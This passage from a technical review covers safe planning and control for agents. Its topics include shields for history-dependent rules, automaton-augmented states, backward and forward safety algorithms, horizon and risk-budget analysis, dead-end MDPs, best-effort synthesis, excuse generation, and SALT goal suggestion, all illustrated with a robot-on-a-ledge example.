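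The formula uses the last k + 1 states, so a rule of order k is a test on a window of that length. Cano and his co-authors also proved the converse. When there are finitely many states, any test on windows of k + 1 states can be written as a rule of order k, because the derivatives identify the window. The position gives s_t, the speed then gives s_{t−1}, the acceleration gives s_{t−2}, and so on. A designer can therefore write quite specific requirements as rules, such as braking harder the closer the car is to a wall.

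A shield (a component that blocks unsafe actions before the agent carries them out) needs to store only k states, including the current one, to enforce a rule of order k. The state that the proposed action would lead to is the last one in the window. For a speed limit, the shield needs to store only the current position.

Some rules need all k states, and Cano and colleagues constructed a game that shows this for each k from 2 upwards. When k = 3, the environment shows the agent a bit, 0 or 1. The agent then passes through two corridor cells that look the same whichever bit it saw, and it must announce the bit on leaving the second. An agent that remembers three states still has the bit in memory when it has to choose. An agent that remembers two has only the corridor cells in memory, so it must act the same way in both cases and can't guarantee the right answer.

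Designers usually combine such rules, for example by requiring a car to avoid a wall, keep to a speed limit and brake gently. Combining them lets unsafe labels carry over from short windows to longer ones. Suppose that, after two successive positions (s₁, s₂), no policy can guarantee that the car will avoid the wall and keep to the speed limit. Adding an acceleration limit can't make this easier, so every window of three positions that ends in (s₁, s₂) is also unsafe. If the acceleration limit replaced the speed limit instead of adding to it, the longer window might be safe.

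Where the short window sits in the long one also matters. If two positions already break the speed limit, any longer window that contains them contains a violation. If they are merely unsafe, the car may have avoided a violation afterwards by luck, like a robot that gets off the bridge without falling, so only the longer windows that end in those two positions are certain to be unsafe.

Cano and his co-authors used this to compute shields level by level. They find the safe positions, then the safe pairs among those, then the safe triples, discarding at each level every window whose ending is already unsafe. They compared this with a direct method, which handles the full rule at once and remembers k states, and with a baseline that remembers k + 1. In the worst case, the running time of both improved methods grows with |S|^(k+1) × |A|, for |S| states and |A| actions.

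That bound is less prohibitive than it looks because most histories can't occur. One test used a grid with coordinates from 0 to 40, which has 1,681 positions and so about 4.75 billion sequences of three positions. The car can reach at most 36 positions in one step, so at most about 2.2 million of those sequences are possible.

The experiments simulated a car on a two-dimensional grid, where the shield had to withstand the worst case of random-looking disturbances. With a time limit of 60 seconds on a laptop, the baseline finished six of the ten settings, the direct method eight and the level-by-level method nine.

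| Setting | Baseline | Direct | Level by level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40 grid, order 3 | 39.7 s | 1.92 s | 1.37 s |
| 540 × 120 grid, order 4, limits 5, 2, 8, 10 | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s |
| 20 × 20 grid, order 5, limits 4, 4, 6, 6, 20 | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.54 s |
| 20 × 20 grid, order 5, limits 3, 3, 6, 10, 20 | 46.5 s | 5.44 s | 6.52 s |

The level-by-level method is faster when the lower levels rule out many windows. In the 540 × 120 setting, it removed almost 90% of the windows at both levels where pruning was measured. In the last row of the table, it removed none until the final level, and the extra bookkeeping made it slower than the direct method. Memory use followed a similar pattern. For the 20 × 20 grid with limits 4, 4, 6, 6 and 20, the baseline used about 4,661 megabytes, the direct method 789 and the level-by-level method 132.

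All these guarantees are for a car that moves on a grid in discrete steps. Cano and his co-authors left open how such a shield affects the continuous motion of a real vehicle.

### Adding memory to the state

For some rules, no fixed window is long enough. Suppose the robot may step onto the bridge only once. The path (ledge, middle of the bridge, ledge) obeys this rule, but two copies of it joined together break it. If the robot waits on the ledge long enough between the two visits, a shield that stores only a fixed number of recent states will no longer have a record of the first.

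The general remedy is to add memory to the state. An automaton, a simple machine with finitely many memory values, reads each state as it occurs and updates its value. For the bridge rule, it needs three values: no visits, one visit, and more than one. We treat the place and the memory value together as the state, so (ledge, no visits) and (ledge, one visit) are different states. We then forbid every state whose memory value is "more than one".

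The rule now applies to single states, so the joining proof works again. A path that starts at (ledge, no visits) can't follow one that ends at (ledge, one visit), because those are different states.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies this construction to Markov decision processes. An automaton recognizes bad prefixes, so the probability of breaking the rule becomes the probability of reaching a forbidden combination of state and memory. One rule, for the Atari game Seaquest, requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Its automaton has 31 memory values, so the combined model has at most 31 times as many states as the game. Storing windows of 30 states instead would multiply the number of states far more.

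The method covers only rules that a finite memory can track. "Never put down more parcels than you have picked up" is a safety rule, but no finite automaton can track it if the number of parcels is unlimited. Combining rules can also multiply the memory required, because the combined automaton may need a separate value for every combination of the original automata's values. Two automata with 5 and 31 values can require one with 155.

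### Working backwards from the forbidden states

If a state includes all the relevant history, whether it is unsafe doesn't depend on how the agent got there. A planner can therefore label each state once, by working backwards from the forbidden states, and use that label on every path through it.

Schmalz and Jain adapted a method for doing this from the theory of two-player games, in which one player tries to reach certain states and the other tries to prevent it. They call their version Prop-U.

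1. Mark every forbidden state as unsafe and put it on a list.
2. Take a state off the list, and cross off every action, in any state, that could lead to it.
3. If a permitted state has no actions left, mark it as unsafe and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

In cases B and C of the ledge example, the list starts with the river and the flower bed. The cases differ only in where waiting on the ledge leads.

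| State taken off the list | Actions crossed off | Newly unsafe in case B | Newly unsafe in case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | every action in the middle of the bridge; stepping onto the bridge from the ledge; in case C, also waiting on the ledge | middle of the bridge | middle of the bridge |
| Flower bed | entering the flower bed from the ledge | none | ledge |
| Middle of the bridge | none that were still available | none | none |
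| Ledge (case C only) | none that were still available | – | none |

In case B the ledge keeps one action, waiting, so it is safe. In case C the ledge loses its last action when the algorithm processes the flower bed. That leaves only the gate unmarked, and the robot has no safe way to get there.

To prove the algorithm correct, we need to show that it marks every unsafe state and no safe ones.

To show that every marked state is unsafe, we take the states in the order in which the algorithm marks them. The forbidden states are unsafe by definition. The algorithm marks any other state only after crossing off all its actions, which means that each action could lead to a state marked earlier. If those earlier states are all unsafe, then whatever the agent does, it might end up in a state from which no policy can guarantee avoiding the forbidden states, so the newly marked state is unsafe too.

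When the list is empty, every unmarked state still has at least one action that the algorithm hasn't crossed off. None of that action's possible outcomes is marked, because the algorithm has crossed off every action that could lead to a marked state. An agent that starts in an unmarked state and always takes such an action therefore stays in unmarked states forever. It never enters a forbidden state, because all forbidden states are marked.

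This half of the proof also supplies a safe policy, which is to take any action that is still available.

### Searching forwards instead

The computation needed for backward propagation grows at worst in proportion to the number of transitions, meaning the combinations of a state, an action and a possible outcome. Schmalz and Jain think it unlikely that any algorithm has a better worst case. In their experiments, however, the method was unusable because it ran out of memory while listing the forbidden states, before it had propagated anything. Some of their problems have up to 80 integer variables bounded by 70. With 70 values each, 80 variables have about 10¹⁴⁷ combinations, and too many of these are forbidden to list. They also tried representing whole sets of states in compressed form, but the representation grew too large after a few steps.

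The alternative is to search forwards from the state in question for a safe policy. TarjanSafe, an earlier algorithm that Jain helped to develop, follows one action after another and looks for a cycle in which the agent can stay without entering a forbidden state. In case B, if it tries waiting first, it finds that waiting leads back to the ledge and labels the ledge safe without having to check the river or the flower bed.

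A forward search can also repeat a lot of work. Schmalz and Jain constructed a family of problems with d layers between a start and an end, in which each state has one action with up to two outcomes. There are 2d + 2 states and 2ᵈ paths from start to end, and the end leads back to the start. None of the states is forbidden, so all are safe. But TarjanSafe can't confirm that any state in the cycle is safe until it has finished with the whole cycle, so it expands the same states repeatedly as it follows every path. With 30 layers, the problem has 62 states but more than a billion paths. TarjanSafe's running time is therefore exponential in the worst case. Backward propagation would finish such a problem at once, because its list is empty from the start.

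Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm, iPI, is meant to keep the advantages of both. It starts from an initial policy and makes passes through the states that the policy could visit, checking each state at most once per pass. If the policy's action in a state could lead to a state already known to be unsafe, iPI switches to another action. If every action could, it marks the state as unsafe too. Because iPI may rely on a state early in a pass and find only later that it is unsafe, it repeats the process until a pass meets no unsafe states or the starting state is marked unsafe.

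If a pass doesn't settle the question, it marks at least one more state, so there can't be more passes than states. In the table, n is the number of states, m is the number of actions (counted separately for each state), and b is the largest number of outcomes of any action.

| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Backward propagation | proportional to the number of forbidden states | proportional to b × m |
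| TarjanSafe | proportional to the number of states the smallest safe policy visits | exponential |
| iPI | same as TarjanSafe | at most proportional to b × m × n |

For the problem with 30 layers, b × m × n is 2 × 62 × 62, or 7,688.

Schmalz and Jain compared iPI with TarjanSafe on existing benchmarks, including stacking blocks, transporting packages, following a car and balancing a pendulum. They found no significant difference, and iPI solved almost every problem within a second. They then added a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird moves up or down to avoid obstacles and may or may not drift to the right at each move. When the bird reaches the right-hand edge it goes back to the left, so a safe policy has to keep it flying forever. On safe states in this game, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's. On unsafe states the algorithms again differed little,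 because both could usually prove a state unsafe before following many paths.

Schmalz and Jain designed the Flappy Bird problem to trigger TarjanSafe's weakness, so it doesn't show how often the weakness matters in practice. On the older benchmarks, the weakness hardly mattered. The case for iPI is that it adds almost no overhead on those benchmarks and avoids the exponential blow-up on problems like Flappy Bird.

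### From K steps to for ever

Algorithms often check only a limited number of steps ahead, but a state that is safe for K steps may not be safe forever. The car from the previous section is 50 metres from a wall and travelling at 30 metres per second. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall after 2.5 seconds. A check that looks only 2 seconds ahead will find no collision and label the state safe.

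Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a doctoral dissertation from October 2026, studies unavoidable collisions of this kind, which can also result from the robot's orientation or the obstacle's own movement. Most of the methods in the dissertation learn from safety values computed on a grid of states, which limits them to simple robot models. To handle larger ones, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026), in *VertexCBF*, computed the values by a search with a limited horizon,

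V^K(x) = max over control sequences of [min over k ≤ K of c(x_k)],

where x_k is the state after k steps and c is positive in permitted states and negative in forbidden ones. The search finds the K controls that keep the worst moment as far as possible from a violation.

We can work out the car's label at different horizons using c, the distance left before the wall (negative beyond it). As before, we ignore the impact and let the car continue past the face of the wall.

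| How far ahead the search looks | Label |
|---|---|
| 1 second | +24 m |
| 2 seconds | +6 m |
| 3 seconds | −4 m |
| 4 seconds or more | −6.25 m |

The label never rises as the horizon grows, because a longer path has more moments at which things can go wrong. So if the label from a short horizon is wrong, it overstates how safe the state is. The label becomes exact once the path reaches a point from which the agent can maintain its margin forever. The car reaches that point after 3.75 seconds, when it has stopped.

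The search for the best control sequence can also cause errors. In the systems that Derajić and his co-authors consider, the best control is almost always an extreme one, such as full braking or a full turn, so the search tries only those. Even so, four extreme controls over 20 steps give 4²⁰ sequences, or about a trillion. For large problems the search keeps only the most promising partial sequences and may discard the best one, which would make the label too low and so too cautious. A short horizon makes the label too high, so a designer who has to save computing time takes less risk by narrowing the search than by shortening the horizon.

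Derajić and colleagues tested the approach on 15 systems, and it recovered large safe sets on problems where the methods they compared it with were too cautious or failed. They have no formal bound on the error, though, and recommend checking each learned function by running the system from many sampled states.

There are two standard ways to extend a safety guarantee from K steps to an unlimited number. One is to require the path to end in a set of permitted states where the agent always has an action that keeps it in the set, whatever the outcome. An agent that reaches the set after K safe steps can then stay there forever, so the whole run is safe. A parked car is in such a set, and so is the robot on the ledge in case B. If outcomes are uncertain, every possible outcome of the K steps must end in the set.

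Derajić used this idea in two of the dissertation's methods, in which the robot plans a short path that must end in a learned safe set. In simulations and on real robots, these methods avoided collisions better than purely geometric ones, especially when the planned paths were short. A robot can also use such an ending as a verified way out while still pursuing its goal, as later sections describe.

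The other way is to show that a longer check couldn't change the answer. If there are n permitted states, looking n steps ahead is always enough. The set of states from which the agent can guarantee K safe steps can only shrink as K grows, and if one more step leaves it unchanged, no further step will change it. It can therefore shrink at most n times. In case C, looking one step ahead is enough to show that the ledge is unsafe, because all three options there may lead directly to a forbidden state.

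In practice n is usually enormous, so researchers in model checking, which verifies programs and circuits automatically, look for earlier stopping points. They ask whether a system that follows fixed rules could ever reach a forbidden state from its starting states. Ishii and Fujii (2020), in *Formalizing the Soundness of the Encoding Methods of SAT-based Model Checking*, set out several tests for this. Each test first checks that all paths of up to k steps from a starting state are safe, and then adds one of three conditions:

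- no path of k steps from a starting state is free of loops;
- no loop-free path of k steps ends in a forbidden state;
- whenever k + 1 permitted states follow one another, the next state is also permitted.

The conditions about loops work because we can cut every loop out of a path to a forbidden state and still have a path that leads there. So if every loop-free path from the start is shorter than k steps, the safe paths already checked cover every state the system can reach. The last condition is a form of induction, called k-induction, in which each safe stretch guarantees that the next step is also safe.

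Ishii and Fujii illustrate the tests with a circuit that stores a number from 0 to 7. It starts at 4 or more, and each step replaces the number s with the remainder when 2s + 1 is divided by 8. The forbidden number is 0. Starting from 4, the circuit goes through 1, 3 and 7 and then stays at 7, so no loop-free path has four steps and the first condition holds from k = 4. The condition about paths that end in a forbidden state holds from k = 1, because 2s + 1 is always odd, so nothing leads to 0. For the same reason, induction succeeds even at k = 0.

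Induction can also fail when the system is safe. In case B, a robot that starts on the ledge and always waits, wherever it is, never leaves the ledge. But if it were in the middle of the bridge, it could wait there for any number of steps without slipping and then fall into the river. So for every k, there is a run of k + 1 permitted states followed by the river, and k-induction never succeeds. The tests that consider only loop-free paths avoid this problem, because waiting in the middle of the bridge is a loop. The test for loop-free paths from the start succeeds at k = 1, and the test for loop-free paths into a forbidden state at k = 2.

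Ishii and Fujii used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that a system that passes any of these tests is safe forever. They did not prove that every safe system eventually passes.

### When every step carries some risk

When a designer accepts some risk instead of demanding a guarantee, the risks of short paths add up. If every action has a 5% chance of ending in the river, given that the robot hasn't fallen in yet, the chance of a fall within n actions is

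1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Actions | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 14 | 51.2% |
| 50 | 92.3% |

Limiting the risk of each step therefore doesn't limit the risk of the whole path. If the risk per step stays the same and the agent keeps going, the total risk approaches 100%, however small each step's risk is. Risk also builds up when paths are joined. If the threshold is 5%, two paths that each just meet it combine into one with a risk of 9.75%, which is over the threshold.

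To limit the risk of the whole path, the designer can divide it up as a budget. Let εₜ be the largest chance of entering a forbidden state that the agent may accept at step t. The chance that it enters one at any step is at most the sum of all the εₜ, so if the sum is at most ε, the path's risk is too. For a path of 14 steps and a threshold of 5%, an equal division allows about 0.36% per step. If the path has no fixed length, the allowances have to shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example

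εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²), for t = 0, 1, 2, …,

which adds up to exactly ε. With ε = 5%, the agent may accept about 3% at the first step, 0.76% at the second and 0.03% at the tenth. An agent that needs to take its main risk late in the run would be badly served by this schedule.

RECREG compares each allowance with the total risk of taking the proposed action and then following a backup policy for the rest of the run. If the risk is too high, the agent follows the backup policy instead. Goodall and Belardinelli state that the whole run meets the threshold if the allowances add up to no more than ε and the backup policy meets the threshold from the start. These conditions don't seem to be enough, because they leave out the risk the backup policy takes. Suppose the threshold is 5%, divided equally between two steps. The agent starts in a place where every action has a 4.5% risk, so RECREG rejects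 whatever it proposes and the backup policy takes the 4.5% risk. If the agent survives, it can choose between a harmless action and one with a 2.4% risk, and RECREG allows the risky one because its risk is below the step's 2.5% allowance. The total risk is 4.5% + 95.5% × 2.4%, or about 6.8%.

Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running budget, which they recommend because equal division is usually too cautious. After each step it survives, the agent subtracts the immediate risk it just took and divides the remainder by the probability of surviving that step. If a robot with a 10% budget takes a 5% risk by stepping onto the bridge and doesn't fall, it has (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 5.3%, left, which is enough for the 5% risk of the second move. If the agent accounts for every risk this way, including those of the backup policy, the total risk stays within the threshold.

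The choice of horizon also matters when estimating the risk of the rest of a run. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that if an action's long-run risk exceeds its allowance, this will show up within some finite number of steps, and they suggest increasing that number until the agent is as safe as required. Small, steady risks are the hardest to detect this way. Suppose a robot patrols the river bank forever, with a 0.1% chance of slipping in at each step. Its risk over 50 steps is 4.9%, so a 50-step check with a 5% threshold would pass it, while a 52-step check would reject it.

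## When the goal cannot be reached without harm

In case B the robot can stay safe by waiting on the ledge, but it has no safe way to the gate. A planner that avoids the forbidden states will find no plan that reaches it. The robot's next step should depend on why no such plan exists.

### Three reasons for finding no plan

| Finding | What would establish it | Example on the ledge |
|---|---|---|
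| No route exists | a complete search finds no path to the goal even without the safety rules | the bridge has collapsed and a wall surrounds the flower bed |
| Every route enters a forbidden state or risks it | a path exists without the safety rules, but no policy guarantees reach-avoid with them | case B |
| The model is too incomplete to tell | a safe plan exists for some values of the unknown facts but not for others | the robot doesn't know whether the detour is open |

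The planner first drops the safety rules and looks for any sequence of actions and outcomes that ends at the goal. In case B it finds two, one over the bridge and one through the flower bed. It then restores the rules and checks whether any policy guarantees reach-avoid from the ledge. None does, so the obstacle is harm rather than a missing route. Both tests need a complete search, because a planner that runs out of time or looks only a few steps ahead can miss a route or policy that exists.

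To test whether missing information matters, the planner can solve the problem repeatedly with different values for the unknown facts. If the robot has a safe plan only when the detour is open, it should find out whether the detour is open, provided it can do so safely.

This works only for facts that the model lists as unknown. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) describes a household robot whose vision system sometimes failed to detect an object on a table. If the user's goal required that object, the planner could find no plan. It reasoned correctly from its model, in which the table was empty, but the model was wrong. Searching within the model cannot expose this kind of mistake, so someone has to check the model against the world.

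### Ranking safety above the goal

Suppose the model is correct and the robot is in case B. One rule is to rank safety strictly above the goal. The robot first keeps only the policies with the lowest probability of entering a forbidden state, then chooses the one most likely to reach the gate. Staying on the ledge has a risk of 0, crossing the bridge has a risk of 9.75%, and walking through the flower bed is certain to do harm. The first step leaves only staying, so the robot waits. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints rank safety above the goal in the same way, but without probabilities.

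The alternative is a single reward that mixes safety with the goal. Suppose the robot gets 1 for reaching the gate, loses R for falling into the river and loses F for crushing the flowers, with no discounting. Its expected rewards are

waiting: 0;

bridge: 0.9025 − 0.0975R;

flower bed: 1 − F.

Waiting is best only if the other two options have negative values, which requires R to be more than 0.9025/0.0975, or about 9.26, and F to be more than 1. A robot with R = 10 and F = 2 therefore waits, just as it would under strict ranking.

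But the two robots wait for different reasons, and the reward-maximizing robot's decision is easier to change. With R = 10, it will cross if it estimates the chance of a fall at 4.5% per move instead of 5%, or if someone doubles the reward for reaching the gate and forgets to double the penalties. Under strict ranking, the robot waits however large the reward is, and in case B it needs to know only that a fall is possible, not how likely it is. The designer also doesn't have to choose a numerical penalty for the harm.

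The main objection to strict ranking is that even a negligible risk outweighs any benefit. Suppose each move on the bridge has a one-in-a-million chance of a fall, and the robot is carrying medicine to someone who will die without it. Under strict ranking the robot still waits, although people routinely accept risks of this size for much smaller benefits. With a single reward of 1 for the gate, the robot crosses unless the penalty for a fall is more than about 500,000.

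The objection is stronger in realistic models, where even waiting carries some risk. If the ledge has a one-in-ten-million chance of crumbling and an otherwise harmless detour has a two-in-ten-million chance of a rockfall, strict ranking keeps the robot on the ledge. The goal matters only when two policies have exactly the same risk, which will almost never happen.

A risk threshold avoids this by treating all sufficiently small risks as acceptable and choosing among the remaining policies based on the goal. A threshold of 0.01% would allow the one-in-a-million bridge and still forbid the one in case B. However, the threshold is the same whether the robot is carrying medicine or a newspaper, and risks below it still add up over repeated errands.

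Strict ranking is most convincing when the robot has an option with no appreciable risk and nobody can justify a numerical weight for the harm. When every option carries some risk, the designer needs at least a threshold for acceptable risk. If the size of the benefit should also matter, the designer has to compare it with the harm.

### Dead ends and the price of giving up

Planning researchers met a related difficulty in the stochastic shortest path problem, the standard MDP model for finding the policy with the lowest expected cost to a goal. The model assumes that from every state some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. A dead end such as the river breaks this assumption. An agent stuck there accumulates cost forever, so if every policy risks the river, every policy has an infinite expected cost and the planner can't rank them.

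*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes two criteria for such problems. The first applies when failure has a finite penalty. In the paper's example, someone remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A private jet would almost certainly get there in time, but a cheap flight with a connection might be the better choice, because missing the concert loses only the price of the ticket. The second criterion applies when no finite penalty is large enough, as in planning an ascent of Everest. It first maximizes the probability of reaching the goal, then chooses, among the policies that achieve that maximum, one that minimizes the expected cost of the runs that reach the goal.

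The finite price D needs some care. Suppose the agent pays D only on entering a dead end. Let D be 10, and consider a state whose only action costs 1.1 and leads to a dead end with probability 0.9 and to the goal with probability 0.1. The expected cost of that state is 1.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.1, so it counts as worse than a dead end even though the agent might still reach the goal. Kolobov and his co-authors fixed this by letting the agent give up anywhere at price D. The lowest expected cost from state s is then

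J(s) = min{ D, min over actions a of [c(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′)] },

where c is the cost of the action, T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Giving up works like an extra action that ends the task at cost D, so existing algorithms can solve the problem with little change.

Neither criterion ranks safety above the goal in case B. If the robot maximizes its probability of reaching the gate, it goes through the flower bed, which is forbidden but always leads to the gate. If a designer blocks that route, the robot takes the bridge rather than waiting, because a 90.25% chance of arriving is better than none.

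With a finite penalty D for failing to reach the goal, the robot may give up, but raising D makes it more willing to risk the river, because D is the same whether the robot drowns or stays safely on the ledge. Suppose the flower bed is blocked and each move has a penalty of 1. Crossing has an average penalty of 1.95 + 0.0975D, because the robot makes 1.95 moves on average and incurs D if it falls. Giving up has a penalty of D, so the robot crosses if D is more than about 2.16. To make drowning worse than giving up, the designer has to add a separate penalty K for a fall. With D = 3, the robot stays on the ledge if K is more than about 7.8.

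Kolobov and colleagues also proved that the two criteria agree once D is large enough. In their example, a risky action costs 1 and has a 50% chance of leading to a dead end, while a safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. The risky action's expected cost is 1 + 0.5D, which equals 3 when D is 4. For any larger D, the agent prefers the safe action, as it would if D were infinite. When D is exactly 4, the agent is indifferent between the two, even though the safe action reaches the goal twice as often.

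Similarly, if a robot has finitely many policies to choose from, some finite penalty for entering forbidden states will make it behave as though safety came first. But the size of that penalty depends on the problem. It is about 9.26 for the river in case B and about 500,000 for the one-in-a-million bridge, so a penalty that works for one problem may fail for another. Kolobov and his co-authors knew of no principled way to choose D, though they found it easy to guess in practice.

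They tested both criteria on 21 benchmark problems, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. A penalty of D = 500 gave a policy that was optimal under both criteria every time, and finding it was at least ten times faster than solving the infinite-penalty version. Raising D to 500 million changed the running time by at most a factor of 1.5. This speed depended on heuristics that recognized most dead ends immediately. Without them, the planner raised the estimated penalty for each dead end step by step towards D, and running times grew by orders of magnitude.

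### Best-effort strategies

A planner without probabilities can't maximize its chance of success, but it can still rule out strategies that are strictly worse than another. *Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) compares strategies by the environments in which they succeed, where an environment is a complete rule for how the world responds to the agent's actions. One strategy strictly dominates another if it achieves the goal in every environment where the other does, and in at least one where the other fails. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates.

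A best-effort strategy always exists, even when no strategy can guarantee the goal. If some strategy can guarantee the goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly the ones that guarantee it.

Aminof and his co-authors describe the same idea in terms of histories. A history is winning if the agent can guarantee the goal from there, pending if it can reach the goal only with some luck, and losing if it can't reach the goal at all. A best-effort strategy guarantees the goal after a winning history and keeps success possible after a pending one.

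Their algorithm turns the goal and the assumptions about the environment into a game on a graph. It solves the game once as if the environment were an opponent and once as if it were a partner. The agent follows the first strategy wherever it guarantees success and the second everywhere else. In the worst case, the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas that specify the problem, but the same is true of ordinary synthesis, which returns nothing if it can't guarantee the goal.

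The assumptions have to restrict the set of environments. Aminof and colleagues show that changing the goal to "if the environment keeps the rules, succeed" is not equivalent and can go badly wrong. In their example, the Star Wars droid C-3PO is forced to load boxes at a space port, where the guards dismantle any droid that stops while boxes are waiting. Under the altered goal, a strategy that loads nothing on the first step can count as best effort because it does well in an environment where the guards break their own rule, even though the droid is certain to be dismantled if they keep it.

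In case B, suppose the goal is to reach the gate without entering a forbidden state. Waiting forever doesn't achieve this in any environment. Crossing the bridge achieves it in every environment where the bridge holds, so crossing strictly dominates waiting forever, and a best-effort robot must eventually cross. It may wait for a while first, since the definition sets no deadline.

Best effort has the opposite flaw to strict ranking. It treats falling into the river and staying on the ledge as the same failure, so it would send the robot over the bridge even if the bridge held only once in a million attempts.

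De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, adapted the method to planning problems, where the goal is usually short but the description of the world is long. In their example, a robot builds an arch of blocks beside a person who can always take it apart. No strategy guarantees that the arch gets built, but the person may help or make a mistake, so the robot should keep trying. They report that their technique scales much better than translating the whole planning problem into logic, and that it adds only a small overhead to searching for a guaranteed plan. Best effort is sensible for the arch because a failed attempt does no harm.

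The ledge requires two goals, ranked by importance. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025) provide a method for this in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*. The designer lists increasingly demanding objectives, each of which includes the one before. At every point, an adaptive strategy guarantees the most demanding objective it can and, without giving up that guarantee, keeps open the chance of achieving more.

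In one example, a robot must clean an office and, preferably, a laboratory behind security gates, which the building manager may close at any time. A best-effort strategy for cleaning both rooms could send the robot to the laboratory first, where it might get locked in and never clean the office. The adaptive strategy cleans the office and then goes to the laboratory if the gates are still open. An adaptive strategy always exists, and the time needed to compute it grows only with the square of the number of objectives.

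In the ledge example, the basic objective is to avoid forbidden states, and the more demanding one is to also reach the gate. In case B the adaptive robot stays on the ledge, because crossing would give up its existing guarantee of avoiding forbidden states. Suppose a warden will decide after one step whether to reopen the detour. The robot waits for the decision, takes the detour if it opens, and otherwise stays where it is. It is as cautious as it would be under strict ranking, but it doesn't permanently give up on the goal.

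*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the idea to models whose probabilities are uncertain. A robust policy has the best result under the least favourable probabilities, but several policies may tie. Suppose two bridges each have at worst a 10% chance of a fall, but under the most favourable probabilities the chance is 2% for the first and 8% for the second. Worst-case planning allows either bridge, but a best-effort policy takes the first. In the paper's test, the planner first computes the best worst-case policy. If several policies tie, it repeats the calculation with the most favourable probabilities, using only the actions that lead to the tied policies. A unique winner in either calculation is a best-effort policy.

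### Finding what would have to change

The robot can also look for a change that would make the task possible, which Göbelbecker and his co-authors call an excuse. For example, the robot might have a plan for tidying the table if the kitchen door were unlocked. An excuse may change the starting state or add objects, but it may not simply make the goal true.

In one of their examples, a robot in room 0 has to reach room 1. The doors to rooms 1 and 2 are locked. The key to room 1 is in room 2, and the key to room 2 is in room 1. The robot could enter room 1 if its door were unlocked, but this is a shallow explanation, because the robot could unlock that door itself if it could get into room 2. So Göbelbecker and colleagues distinguish three grades of excuse:

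- An acceptable excuse contains no unnecessary changes. Moving both keys to room 0 isn't acceptable, because moving one is enough.
- A good excuse is one that no deeper excuse explains. Two excuses that explain each other can both be good. If the door to room 2 were unlocked, the robot could eventually get the key to it, and if it had that key, it could unlock the door.
- A perfect excuse is a good excuse with the lowest total cost, where the designer sets a cost for each kind of change.

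To find excuses, they turn the search into another planning problem.

1. Add artificial actions that change facts in the starting state or introduce new objects. To limit their number, include only changes that could matter to a good excuse.
2. Allow these actions only before the first ordinary action.
3. Make them so expensive that saving one change is always worth more than shortening the plan.
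4. Find the cheapest plan. The artificial actions in it are an acceptable excuse.
5. If the excuse changes something the robot could have changed itself, look for what would have let the robot do so, and repeat.

For the usual planning languages, deciding whether an excuse exists is in the same complexity class as planning if the number of new objects is limited. If the number is unlimited and the language is expressive enough, no algorithm can decide every case.

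The main experiments used 17 problems from planning competitions, each made unsolvable by deleting facts or objects. Each problem had four flawed versions, with more deleted each time, for a total of 68. Within 30 minutes, a fast search that doesn't guarantee the lowest-cost excuse found excuses for 60 of them, and an optimal search did so for 29. The fast search's excuses usually had only slightly higher costs. On one logistics problem, it took 1.08 seconds to find an excuse with a cost of 5.5, while the optimal search took 1,176 seconds to find one with a cost of 3.5. Neither search found an excuse for any flawed version of the two largest storage problems.

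In case B, a natural excuse is "if the detour were open, I could reach the gate". The user can see from this what to fix, and the kind of fact it changes also helps to separate the three findings. If the robot has seen that the detour is closed, someone would have to open it, but if the model has no information about the detour, the robot may only need to go and look. The experiments used a penalty of 0.5 for filling in a missing value and 1 for changing a known one, which biased the search towards explanations that depend on missing information.

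Excuses need an extra restriction when used with safety rules. A dont-disturb constraint protects only what exists at the start, so the excuse "if there were no flowers in the flower bed" would also make a plan possible. A user who acted on that excuse would do the harm the constraint was meant to prevent. Göbelbecker and his co-authors exclude changes that make the goal true but not changes to protected things, so a designer who combines the two methods should exclude those as well.

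### Suggesting a safer goal

If nobody can change the situation, the robot can propose a different goal. *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024) presents SALT, a system for robots that have learned to pursue goals by imitating demonstrations. Such a robot may fail when given a goal that the demonstrations didn't cover.

SALT uses the reach-avoid value described earlier, which is zero or less when the agent reaches the goal without harm. It treats the requested goal g as an extra state variable that never changes, and trains a neural network to estimate the value V(s; g) of the robot's existing policy. When a user requests a goal, SALT carries it out if V(s; g) ≤ 0. Otherwise it searches for

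the goal g′ most similar to g for which V(s; g′) ≤ 0,

and offers it to the user. With a few objects on a table, SALT can check every one. With a continuous range of destinations, it samples 100 goals close to the requested one and chooses the closest that passes. If none passes, it doubles the variance of the sampling distribution and tries again. It asks the user for a new goal if the wider search also fails.

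The value describes one trained policy, so a positive value means only that this policy is likely to fail. Another policy might reach the same goal safely. SALT's refusal therefore doesn't establish any of the three findings, and more training may solve the problem.

Jeong and her co-authors tested SALT in two simulations. In one, a vehicle drove through a narrow passage to a chosen point, and in the other, a robot arm picked up a mug or one of two bowls. The network predicted about 95% of outcomes correctly in the driving task. In the arm task, it predicted about 75% correctly on starting positions chosen because they were close to the boundary between success and failure. The network had predicted success in nearly half of the runs in that test where the arm failed.

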